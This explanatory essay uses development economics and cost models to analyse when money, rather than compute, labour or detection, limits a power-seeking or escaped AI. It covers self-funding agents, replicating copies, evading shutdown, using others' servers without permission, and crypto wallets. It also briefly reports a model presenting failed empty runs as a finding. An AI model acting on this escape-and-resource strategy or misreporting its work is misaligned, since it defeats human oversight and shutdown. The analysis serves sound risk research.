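# When money is the main limit on an AI that seeks power

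## What an AI seeking power would need, and which abilities matter

In AI safety research, a power-seeking AI is one that acquires resources, influence or freedom from human control because these help it with its other goals. Such an AI would need computing hardware to run on, people to help it, some way of moving things in the physical world, and money. It would rarely be short of all four to the same degree. If somebody gave it a million dollars, it might get a good deal further, or the money might sit unused because nobody would rent it the machines it wanted or because the people whose help it needed did not trust it. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the only limit that, if loosened, would let the AI do more. Whether money is that limit depends largely on what the AI can do, or get, without paying.

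The worry about power-seeking mostly concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, even if it does so incompetently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock. Its goals were fine, because it was trying to make money, as its designers wanted. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. Even a misaligned system need not seek power, though. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. That could do serious harm, but the AI would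 be seeking power only if it also did something like break into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resist when people tried to take the grid away from it. People dispute how likely anyone is to build a system that behaves this way, but we can ask what such a system would lack without settling that dispute.

### What money can buy

Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms that could determine how far an AI's bid for power gets, partly to show that getting power is much harder than seeking it. Most of them have a limit. They fall fairly readily into things an AI can buy, things it can buy only in part, and abilities it must have itself, though Carlsmith does not group them this way.

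An AI seeking power would first need money, which pays for the other things it needs. It might get money by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over wealthy people. Carlsmith adds that how much it could get depends on its starting position, its abilities and the competition. The useful measure is purchasing power, meaning the money the AI controls and can spend on what it needs, which excludes money that sellers won't accept.

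Compute, meaning the hardware and running time an AI needs to operate and copy itself, is the most straightforward purchase. With more of it, the AI can run more copies, run them faster, or train new systems. Carlsmith mentions buying, renting, hacking and manufacturing as ways to get it. Manufacturing seems unlikely, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and an economy full of AI may bid up the price of existing hardware. An AI could still buy or rent compute if sellers accepted it as a customer, but they may not. The models discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which date from 2025 or before, could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, and a bigger budget does not help with a failed check. An AI's access cap for an input is the most that sellers, laws or wary people will let it have, however much it pays.

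Automated infrastructure is also mostly for sale. Carlsmith means things like factories, laboratories, vehicles and drones, which he thinks an AI could control much more easily than equipment that needs human workers. An AI with money could buy or hire some of this infrastructure, but not automation that nobody has built yet.

Carlsmith gives four ways an AI could get human labor: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. Only payment draws directly on the AI's funds. An AI skilled at persuasion could recruit volunteers without paying them. Still, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. But payment is less effective when the job requires the worker to trust the employer or keep quiet about the work.

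Social influence also depends only partly on money. An AI could pay for lobbying or fund a political candidate, both of which fit Carlsmith's examples, but whether people believe its arguments depends on the arguments and on who seems to be making them.

Time also limits two further mechanisms, technology development and capability enhancement, which is Carlsmith's term for an AI improving its existing abilities or gaining new ones. Money pays for the computing and equipment for both. But some science also requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and some kinds of improvement come only through trial and error at the speed of real-world feedback. Doubling the budget may allow twice as many experiments at once, but it will not necessarily make each one finish sooner.

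Destructive capacity, the means to threaten or harm people on a large scale, is probably the hardest item in this middle group to buy, because states try to keep the worst weapons off the market. It may also matter less than fiction suggests. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, by providing goods and services that people want.

The remaining abilities are secrecy, hacking and coordination, which an AI mostly either has or lacks. Secrecy depends on how well it can hide what it is doing, from whom and for how long. Spending can even make this harder, since large projects need large, noticeable facilities. Skill at hacking, which Carlsmith measures against the defenses in place at the time, could get the AI money, or information and compute that it would otherwise have to buy. Coordination may require almost no spending, since copies of one AI might share information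 and work together better than groups of people do.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a rational AI will use the cheapest means of acquiring resources. Such an AI would buy resources only when using its own skills to get them would cost more or fail. Two AIs with the same goals and bank balance but different skills could therefore have quite different uses for an extra million dollars.

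### The capability profile

Four abilities do most to determine what an AI must pay for. They are software skill, persuasion, physical action, and technological edge over others, and an AI's strength in each makes up its capability profile. Weak and strong look roughly like this:

| Ability | A weak AI | A strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software skill | Writes short programs that a person must check and repair | Finishes projects worth weeks of expert work and can get into well-defended systems |
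| Persuasion | Writes fluent messages that most people ignore | Wins committed helpers, some of whom work for nothing |
| Physical action | Has no body or machines and depends on people for every physical task | Operates robots, vehicles and factories that can build more machines |
| Technological edge | Uses the same tools as everyone else | Develops technology that no company or state can match |

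An AI that was very strong in all four would resemble the systems with "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined and that Holden Karnofsky summarizes in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Existing systems are much more uneven. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that by early 2026 agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, the agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

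AI agents have almost no physical ability. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates how much of people's work AI agents could take over, based on the agents publicly available in October 2026. These agents can browse the web, operate a desktop computer and work alone on jobs that take a person several hours, but they have no body or robotics.

These four abilities are a coarse scheme, but they cover most of the longer list of capabilities relevant to loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Planning and self-replication draw heavily on software skill, while deception and the ability to infer what people believe support persuasion. Evading oversight fits badly, as does an AI's awareness of its own situation, including whether someone is testing it. Both affect how well an AI can stay hidden, and METR's findings suggest that an AI can be excellent at software and still poor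 at hiding. The main limit on such an AI would be detection, and extra money might only get it caught sooner. Money can be the main limit only if the AI can hide well enough to spend what it has, or if people tolerate it operating openly.

Technological edge also differs from the other three because it is measured relative to everyone else. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other means large enough for complete world domination. Readers of *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), argued over whether the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec and Inca empires had one. Some noted that a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions, but others pointed to disease, hostages and the many local people who joined the Spanish side. If those allies were essential, even a very large lead in weapons can leave its owner dependent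 on other people's help.

### A remote worker with many copies

Money seems most likely to be the main limit on an AI that is strong in software and persuasion but has little physical ability and no decisive technological edge. Such an AI can earn money and deal with people, but it can't build or carry anything itself, and it has no invention that would let it do without the hardware, parts and services that everyone else uses. It therefore has to buy much of what it lacks.

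Karnofsky's essay describes an AI that has no human body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how close real systems are to this by giving them actual freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The index leaves out projects that require interaction with the client, so it is a much better measure of the ability to produce work than of the ability to win people over.

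Unlike a remote worker, a roughly human-level AI, one about as able as skilled people at work done on a computer, could run as many copies at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that every copy still needs computation, memory, energy and maintenance, and that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can achieve. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes and coordinate unreliably, which weakens Carlsmith's suggestion that they would work together better than people do. Each new copy adds to the AI's expenses and may or may not earn money.

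### Inside the developer's systems, and outside them

Who pays that expense depends on where the AI is running. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent. One escapes its developer's control and must accumulate compute, labor, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. The other is one that an institution has knowingly put to work on its own systems and that goes beyond what the institution intended. The paper also includes mixed cases, such as an authorized agent that starts to gather outside resources of its own.

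An AI still inside its developer's systems may already have access to a lot of compute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that leading AI companies give their employees massive computing clusters, and says it is reasonable to assume that an AI helping to train its successors would also get large amounts of compute. There was no public evidence of what access such systems had. But if the assumption holds, a million dollars would be small compared with the hardware the developer already supplies, and the main limit on the AI would be what its overseers permit and notice. That limit could hold even if the AI were misaligned because, as Uuk and colleagues observe, developers might keep an unaligned system under control with sufficient safety measures.

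An escaped AI, running on machines its developer does not control, must keep finding its own hardware for as long as it runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that needs no human sponsor and supports itself once its expected revenue covers its overhead, which includes the cost of running the model, storage and paid online services. It can grow only with the money left over. Suppose, using invented figures, that one copy earns $60 a day and costs $50 a day to run, and that starting another costs $500. The first copy would need fifty days to save for a second. A gift of a million dollars would be enough to start two thousand at once, provided that somebody will rent the AI the hardware and there is enough paid work for all of them.

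## How to tell whether money is the binding constraint

That AI could receive its million dollars and still be running a single copy a year later if nobody will rent it hardware. Development economists face a similar problem with poor countries, which usually lack many things at once, such as savings, schools and reliable courts. A government that improves one of these may get a burst of growth or almost nothing.

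Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments should look for the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would do most for growth, instead of working through long lists of reforms. They compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved little, invested little and grew slowly. Brazil was short of finance. Its real overnight interest rate went above 30% in the late 1990s, and its economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it wasn't. El Salvador had money but lacked profitable things to invest it in. It had the lowest lending rates in a comparison of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. Remittances from abroad rose sharply, but investment didn't.

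An AI with a large balance could be in either position. A small model makes it possible to work out which.

### A model with fixed proportions

Suppose everything the AI does comes in identical units (all figures in this example are invented). A unit might be a team that runs a business, does research or campaigns for a change in the law. Each unit needs 10 processors and 5 people for a year, always in that proportion, so an eleventh processor is useless without more people. A processor costs $20,000 a year and a person costs $60,000, so a unit costs $200,000 for compute and $300,000 for people, or $500,000 in all.

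The AI also faces an access cap on each input, however much it offers. If it gets nothing free, it has to satisfy all of these:

- units run = the smaller of (processors ÷ 10) and (people ÷ 5)
- $20,000 × processors rented + $60,000 × people hired ≤ budget
- processors rented ≤ the compute cap
- people hired ≤ the people cap

The budget here means the AI's purchasing power.

To find the binding constraint, work out how many units each limit would allow if it were the only one, and take the smallest number. With $50m, the AI can pay for 100 units. If 5,000 processors and 2,000 people are available to it, the caps would allow 500 and 400, so money binds. Changing the budget or a cap can change the answer:

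| Situation | Units the money would pay for | Units the processors would allow | Units the people would allow | Units run | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m; 5,000 processors and 2,000 people available | 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 | None |
| $300m; 5,000 processors and 2,000 people available | 600 | 500 | 400 | 400 | $100m |
| $50m; 500 processors and 2,000 people available | 100 | 50 | 400 | 50 | $25m |

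With $300m, the AI runs out of willing people and has $100m it can't use. With $50m and only 500 processors, it runs out of compute after spending half its money. Like El Salvador, both AIs are limited by something other than money.

### What one more dollar is worth

The shadow price of a limit is how much more the AI could do if that limit were raised by one unit. When the AI has $50m and plenty of processors and people are available, another $1m pays for two more units of output, so money has a shadow price of two units per million dollars. Another thousand processors would make no difference, because the AI is renting only 1,000 of the 5,000 already available. The compute cap has a shadow price of zero, and so does the people cap.

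If the AI has $300m instead, another million dollars is worth nothing to it, but each additional person willing to work for it allows another fifth of a unit.

Mathematicians call the general rule complementary slackness: for any limit, the room to spare times the shadow price is zero. More budget is therefore worth something to the AI only if it is already spending all it has. In Hausmann and colleagues' mathematics, the multiplier on a market distortion works the same way. It measures how much people would gain directly from a small reduction in the distortion, and it falls to zero when the distortion no longer holds anything back.

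The same arithmetic applies to taking money away. If a court froze $10m of the first AI's $50m, that AI would have to close 20 units, whereas the AI with $300m could have $100m frozen without closing any. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) lists a small response among the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, along with unintended harm and people growing tired of reform.

A limit can also be very strict without mattering much. Hausmann and colleagues point out that a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if its businesses have little they want to invest in. Similarly, a cloud company might absolutely refuse to rent the AI more than 5,000 processors, but this wouldn't affect an AI that could afford only 1,000.

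Shadow prices hold only for small changes. If 500 more people became willing to work for the AI with $300m, it could grow from 400 units to 500, but it would then have no spare processors, so another 500 people would add nothing. The main constraint can also change as the AI grows. An AI that starts with $50m, and faces caps of 5,000 processors and 2,000 people, is short of money only until it has $200m. If its budget doubled every year, it would reach that level in two years and then be short of people. Hausmann and colleagues interpret the history of the Dominican Republic this way. Modest reforms brought more than a decade of fast growth, but the country's weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew, and in 2002 it had a banking crisis.

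### Inputs the AI does not pay for

So far the AI has paid for everything. Suppose it again has $50m and the larger caps, but persuades 300 people to volunteer. Paying them would have cost $18m, so the AI can now do 136 units, which would otherwise cost $68m. It needs 680 people for this and pays 380 of them.

If the AI had no volunteers but could use 1,000 processors without paying, it would save $20m and run 140 units. These free processors are valuable even though the compute cap had a shadow price of zero, because raising the cap only lets the AI buy more processors, which it can't afford. Each free processor saves it $20,000, or 0.04 of a unit, and each volunteer saves it $60,000, or 0.12 of a unit.

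In the model, having many volunteers makes extra money more useful to an AI, up to a point. With 1,500 volunteers, the AI has to pay only for processors, so each unit costs $200,000 and $50m is enough for 250 units, which use 1,250 of the volunteers. Another $1m would then add five units instead of two, but another volunteer would add nothing because the AI couldn't afford the processors to go with them. So persuasion alone doesn't free an AI from its budget if it still has to buy hardware. Money stops mattering only if the AI can get enough of every input free, or if something else limits it first.

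Free inputs also have drawbacks that this arithmetic doesn't include. Volunteers may need a lot of the AI's attention, and an owner who discovers the unpaid use of their hardware will probably end it. An AI that constantly has to replace free inputs may be better off buying them.

### Three conditions for money to bind

Money is the binding constraint if the number of units the AI would run with unlimited money would cost more than its budget. That number is either how many it wants to run or how many the caps allow, whichever is smaller. The cost leaves out anything the AI gets free.

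The larger caps would allow the AI with $50m to run 400 units, but those would cost $200m, so money is the binding constraint. If it could get only 500 processors, it could run at most 50 units. Those would cost $25m, which it has, so money would not be the binding constraint.

The cost could come in under the budget because the AI can't buy what it needs, because it doesn't have to, or because it doesn't want very much. So money binds only if all of the following are true:

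1. What the AI lacks is for sale to it.
2. The AI cannot get enough of it free.
3. The AI cannot yet afford the scale it wants.

The last condition is easy to overlook because people often imagine that a power-seeking AI wants unlimited resources. A particular plan can need a fixed amount, even if the AI may eventually want more. If the plan needs 80 units, it costs $40m, and an AI with $50m has $10m to spare. The AI might then be limited by the three years the plan takes, or by the risk that somebody notices.

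These conditions depend on the AI's circumstances as well as its abilities, and its circumstances can change suddenly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that covers its own costs but still runs on one host, or through one account that requires proof of identity. If the company closes that account, the agent stops, however much money it has. In the model, the compute cap and the number of units both fall to zero.

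### Looking for the limit from outside

People investigating a real AI would have to infer its main limit from its behavior, much as growth economists infer a country's, because they would not have a table of the AI's caps. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives four signs that a shortage of skills is holding a country back, which it adapts from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). All four could be applied to an AI, though nobody has tested them on one.

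**A high shadow price.** If skills are scarce, employers should be paying a lot for them. But Santos and Hani warn that a market price can be meaningless when lenders ration credit or a government subsidizes electricity. A list price of $20,000 is equally uninformative about an AI that nobody will rent to. A better measure is how much the AI would pay above the list price. The AI with $25m left over and no more processors to rent would do well to pay three times the normal price, because it could then run almost 28 more units at $900,000 each. An AI that could rent as many processors as it liked at $20,000 would have no reason to pay more.

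If a constraint is binding, loosening it should lead to more activity. Santos and Hani compare countries that greatly expanded schooling after 1970. Ghana's income per person stagnated, while Thailand's boomed despite a smaller increase in schooling. For an AI, the equivalent test is what it does after money arrives. If it soon hires more people and rents more machines, it was probably short of money. If its balance just grows, money probably wasn't the main limit, although the AI might be saving for something large or keeping a reserve.

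**Attempts to get around the limit.** A company that can't find trained workers may start training its own. Similarly, an AI short of money would try to earn more and spend less. If it instead offered large sums to anyone who could get it accepted as a customer, it would probably be short of access, not money.

One test is whether the activities that thrive are those that need little of the scarce resource. Economists call this test "camels and hippos", because you would expect to find camels where water is scarce and hippos where it isn't. In a country short of skills, industries that need few skilled workers should do relatively well. Likewise, an AI short of compute should favor projects that need a lot of labor but little compute, while an AI short of money should favor cheap projects, whatever resources they use.

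These signs are weaker evidence about an AI than about a country. Countries publish wages, interest rates and school records, while an AI avoiding detection would try to leave few records and might spend erratically on purpose. Rodrik concedes that even with countries, one can never be sure of having found the right constraint. But he argues that the method still improves the argument, because anyone who recommends a remedy has to say which constraint they think it loosens and give their evidence. The same applies to remedies meant to tighten a constraint. Someone who wants to stop an AI by freezing its accounts has to explain why they think it is short of money, or soon would be.

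It may also be easier to identify the tightest limit than to predict how far the AI will get. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found this when he asked whether AI research done by AIs could keep accelerating without more hardware or human researchers. In his model, this requires AIs both to take over more kinds of research task and to become more efficient, meaning that they get more research out of each unit of compute. The slower of the two improvements determines the outcome. The acceleration happened in 49% of his simulations, which is close to even odds, but efficiency was the slower improvement in 80% of them. Similarly, an investigator could make quite big mistakes about the caps and still identify the right constraint. In the invented example above, money would still be the binding constraint on the AI with $50m if both caps were only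 a third as large.

### When one input can stand in for another

The model's weakest assumption is that people and processors must be used in fixed proportions. With $50m and 500 processors, the AI in the model leaves $25m unspent because it can't use another person without two more processors. In a real organization, people could do some of the work that the AI's copies would otherwise have done, though less efficiently, so the AI would gain something by spending the remaining $25m.

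A common way to allow for this is a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. Fitted to the same example, it is:

units run = 100 × [0.4 × kʳ + 0.6 × hʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here k is the number of processors divided by 1,000, and h is the number of people divided by 500, so an AI with 1,000 processors and 500 people runs 100 units, as before. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of a unit's cost spent on compute and people. Sigma (σ) measures how easily one input can replace the other. As sigma approaches zero, the formula becomes the fixed recipe. The AI needs some of both inputs when sigma is below one, but could manage with either alone when it is above one.

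Suppose σ is 0.5. The AI with $50m and 500 processors now spends $10m on the processors and the other $40m on 667 people, and runs 80 units instead of 50. Both money and access to processors now limit it. Another $1m would add about 0.7 of a unit, and access to another 100 processors would add about 7.7 units, even with the same budget. Extra money is worth about a third as much to this AI as it would be if processors were plentiful.

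Processors are still scarce, however. Hiring all 2,000 available people would cost another $80m and bring the AI to only about 105 units. Even an unlimited supply of people would not take it past 125. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call this the problem of weak links. When σ is below one, the scarcest task limits the total even with an infinite amount of everything else.

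So much depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an AI seeking power. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven economic growth set it between 0.5 and 0.67, and he uses 0.61. Those figures describe how well different tasks can replace one another in an economy or in AI research, so they are only a rough guide to how well people can replace processors here.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of the two as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, they got 2.58, which would make the two inputs very good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got about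 zero, which means almost fixed proportions. Neither number is very reliable, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The difference still suggests that an AI might easily replace old or small processors with people, but might not be able to replace large clusters at all if it needs them to run its own copies.

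Whether money is the binding constraint also differs from task to task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks can't easily replace one another, but within any one task machines and people are perfect substitutes. An AI can give its bookkeeping to a person or to another copy of itself, whichever is cheaper. If it also needs somebody to sign for a delivery, more copies won't help. It can get around a shortage of people only by finding more tasks that its copies can do.

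Jones and Tonetti estimate that without this kind of switching, 87% of the productivity growth in American businesses between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. In that scenario, machines improve as they did but do only the tasks they did in 1950. The estimate assumes weak links from the start and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated in each year, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

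Prices can also make it harder to tell which limit binds. In the model, the AI can hire people at $60,000 each until it reaches the cap, and nobody after that. In reality, some people who would refuse $60,000 might accept much more. Suppose the AI with $300m could hire people beyond the first 2,000 at $600,000 each. Each further unit would cost $3.2m, so the $100m that used to be idle would buy about 31 more. Strictly speaking, money is the binding constraint again, since a bigger budget would always buy a little more. But $1m now adds only 0.3 of a unit instead of two. If the AI could persuade 100 of those people to accept ordinary pay, it would save $54m, enough for about 17 more units. It would be misleading to describe this AI simply as short of money when most of what it pays for each further unit goes to overcoming people's reluctance.

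For this reason, comparing shadow prices is often more useful than looking for a single main constraint. A million dollars and a hundred processors are in different units, so a fair comparison needs changes of similar difficulty. There is no perfect way to choose them, but one option is to compare what the AI would gain from a 10% increase in each limit. For the AI with $50m and 500 processors, with σ at 0.5, a 10% larger budget adds about 3.3 units and a 10% higher compute cap adds about 4, so neither limit is clearly the main one. With fixed proportions, the same AI would gain 5 units from the higher compute cap and nothing from the larger budget.

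### An AI that spends money badly

The model also assumes that the AI is competent, so it always buys the right things in the right amounts and every unit works. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives reasons to doubt that the agents available in early 2026 were this competent. They relied on their own earlier output, so a small mistake early in a long job could spread through the rest of it. Failed and repeated attempts also cost money.

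Suppose half of the AI's units fail and produce nothing. Each successful unit then costs $1m, so $50m gets the AI 50 instead of 100. More money would still help, but only half as much. Eliminating the failures would help the AI as much as doubling its budget, so both money and skill are holding it back.

If the AI could keep track of only 30 units at a time, its binding constraint would be skill instead. It would spend $15m and have no good use for the other $35m, even with processors and people available at the usual prices. It could hire people to run more units, but it would need enough judgment to choose good managers and notice if they were cheating it.

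## What strong software skill earns, and what it makes unnecessary to buy

Strong software skill eases the money limit on an AI in two ways. It brings in income, and it lets the AI get some things without buying them. An AI that needs a server, for example, can earn the money to rent one or use somebody else's without permission.

Money seems to be the main limit only for AIs in a middle range of skill, though neither end of that range is sharply defined. An AI below it generally can't cover its own running costs and depends on a sponsor, while an AI above it can generally take anything digital without paying. Those in between earn a living but still have to pay for things, and they are roughly the AIs that can grow by saving.

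### Covering the running costs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a break-even condition for the lower edge. An agent funds itself when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

with everything measured over the same period, such as a day or a week. Revenue only has to be high enough on average, so an agent can have a bad week, provided it has reserves to get through it. The costs are:

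- **Inference:** running the model itself, whether the agent pays an AI company for each piece of text or rents the chips.
- **Tools:** other paid online services, including other companies' models.
- **Cloud:** renting servers and storage.
- **Transactions:** the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- **Retries:** whatever the agent spends on attempts that fail.

A more skilled agent earns more, spends less on retries, and may be able to write tools it would otherwise have to buy. But a stronger model usually costs more to run.

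The paper places this condition within four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, compute and means of payment that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and cover its costs | The company that hosts it shuts it down, whatever its balance |
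| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its memory and keys | Companies shut copies down faster than it can start them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code as markets and rules change, testing each change first | No single organization can easily stop it |

A level 1 agent spends its sponsor's budget. A level 2 agent can save money, and a level 3 agent can use its savings to survive, because it can pay for a new place to run whenever it loses its old one.

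In April 2026, the paper found no agent at level 4. Several partly independent agents existed, but most had only one source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrency tokens whose value depends on jokes and publicity. A change in one platform's rules could have ruined them. The paper argues, against people who think self-funding is too hard, that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything. It could make its money in one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time.

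### Forty-two days to double

Suppose that one copy of an AI costs $2 an hour to run and earns $3, and that starting another copy costs $1,000 (these figures are invented). The first copy saves $24 a day, so it can pay for a second after about 42 days. If every copy saves up to start another, there will be four after 84 days and 256 by the end of the first year. Money is what limits this AI's growth, since a gift of $1m on the first day would let it reach a thousand copies about 14 months sooner.

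The growth rate also depends on whether the copies pool their savings. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes copies with independent wallets and copies that share one. With independent wallets, a lot of money sits idle while each copy saves up $1,000. If the copies share a wallet, they can start a new copy whenever their combined savings reach $1,000, so the doubling time falls towards 29 days and there would be roughly 3,600 copies after a year instead of 256. But anyone who can empty or freeze the shared wallet can stop all of them from replicating.

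Several things could end the doubling before that, most obviously a fall in pay. If the AI earned $2.70 an hour instead of $3, it would need 60 days to save for each new copy, and at $2 it would save nothing. Hundreds of copies offering the same service could easily lower the price that far by themselves.

AIs selling their work anonymously would also compete with every similar model that clients can rent legally. A client who can rent an equally good model for $2 an hour has little reason to pay an anonymous contractor $3, unless the contractor saves them some trouble. An AI's income therefore depends on how much better it is than the models already on sale. An unreleased model that escaped might be able to charge a lot, but a stolen copy of a public model probably couldn't charge much more than its running costs.

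Shutdowns also limit growth. Even if the savings aren't lost when a host closes a copy's account, the number of copies grows only if they last longer than about 42 days on average. The AI may also run out of companies willing to host it. In either case it would still need money to replace copies, but more money wouldn't make the copies last longer or persuade more companies to host them.

### How much paid work AI can do

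The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, which gives some idea of how much they could earn. In October 2025, the best agent produced work as good as a professional's on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Even so, Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the projects. A real freelancer with that record would get bad reviews and lose clients. Freelancers also have to find clients, which the index doesn't measure.

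*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that an AI completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

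The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But people differ a lot in how long they take over the same task, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The horizon is also the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and few clients would accept that success rate.

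Running a business also requires judgment, and AI is weaker at that. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. The best models scored 65% in October 2026, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding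 about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analyzing a data center. That standard is more relevant to an AI trying to earn money, because contractors get paid too. Epoch had also dropped basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates them. An AI's income would probably start this way, with a few narrow services good enough to sell.

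### Doing the job at a profit

An AI can do a job well and still lose money on it. In Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average, or about $35 an hour (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax's cheaper M2.5 model. The $35 figure is based on Anthropic's customer prices, so an escaped copy of Fable 5.2 might cost less to run on rented chips.

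Success rates matter as much as running costs. Suppose each attempt at a job costs an AI $26.54, and clients pay only for the 41.3% of attempts that satisfy them. The AI would have to charge more than $64 a job to make a profit. This example combines figures from two tests, and real freelance projects probably take longer and cost more to attempt. But it shows how an AI could do quite a lot of professional-quality work and still run out of money.

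In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their benchmark focuses on fields where they think the best models are worth most, such as chip design, finance and law. An AI looking for income would have a similar reason to prefer those fields, although clients there may be especially reluctant to hire someone they can't identify.

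*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that few tests count both revenue and costs. The evidence about AI businesses is therefore mostly anecdotal. One agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, or $1.19 an hour if it ran continuously, which would have covered a running cost of $1 an hour but not $2.

An agent called Truth Terminal did far better. Its wallet contained a meme coin called GOAT, and its promotion of the coin raised the value of the holding to over $1m, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025). But a large holding of a meme coin may not sell at the quoted price, so the holding's purchasing power may have been much lower. The coin also owed much of its appeal to the novelty of being promoted by an AI, which later agents can't count on.

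Agents have also lost a lot of money. Marino and Juels mention one called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether. The break-even condition has no separate term for losses like these, but one of them could wipe out years of savings. In the invented example above, a copy that saves $24 a day would need 11 years to replace $100,000.

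People are now trying this with much stronger models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. The most informative trial would last for months, deduct the full cost of running the model from its earnings, and leave the AI to fix its own mistakes. In April 2026, before the big rise in Remote Labor Index scores, *Self-Sovereign Agent* found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods.

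### Holding money without a legal identity

An AI that makes a profit still needs somewhere to keep it. Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI has no legal identity. It can use a person's or company's account with the owner's permission, and payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard have developed products that let AI agents buy things on a customer's behalf. But the account's owner can withdraw permission at any time, so the AI still depends on a sponsor.

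Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it. People can open accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, and so can software.

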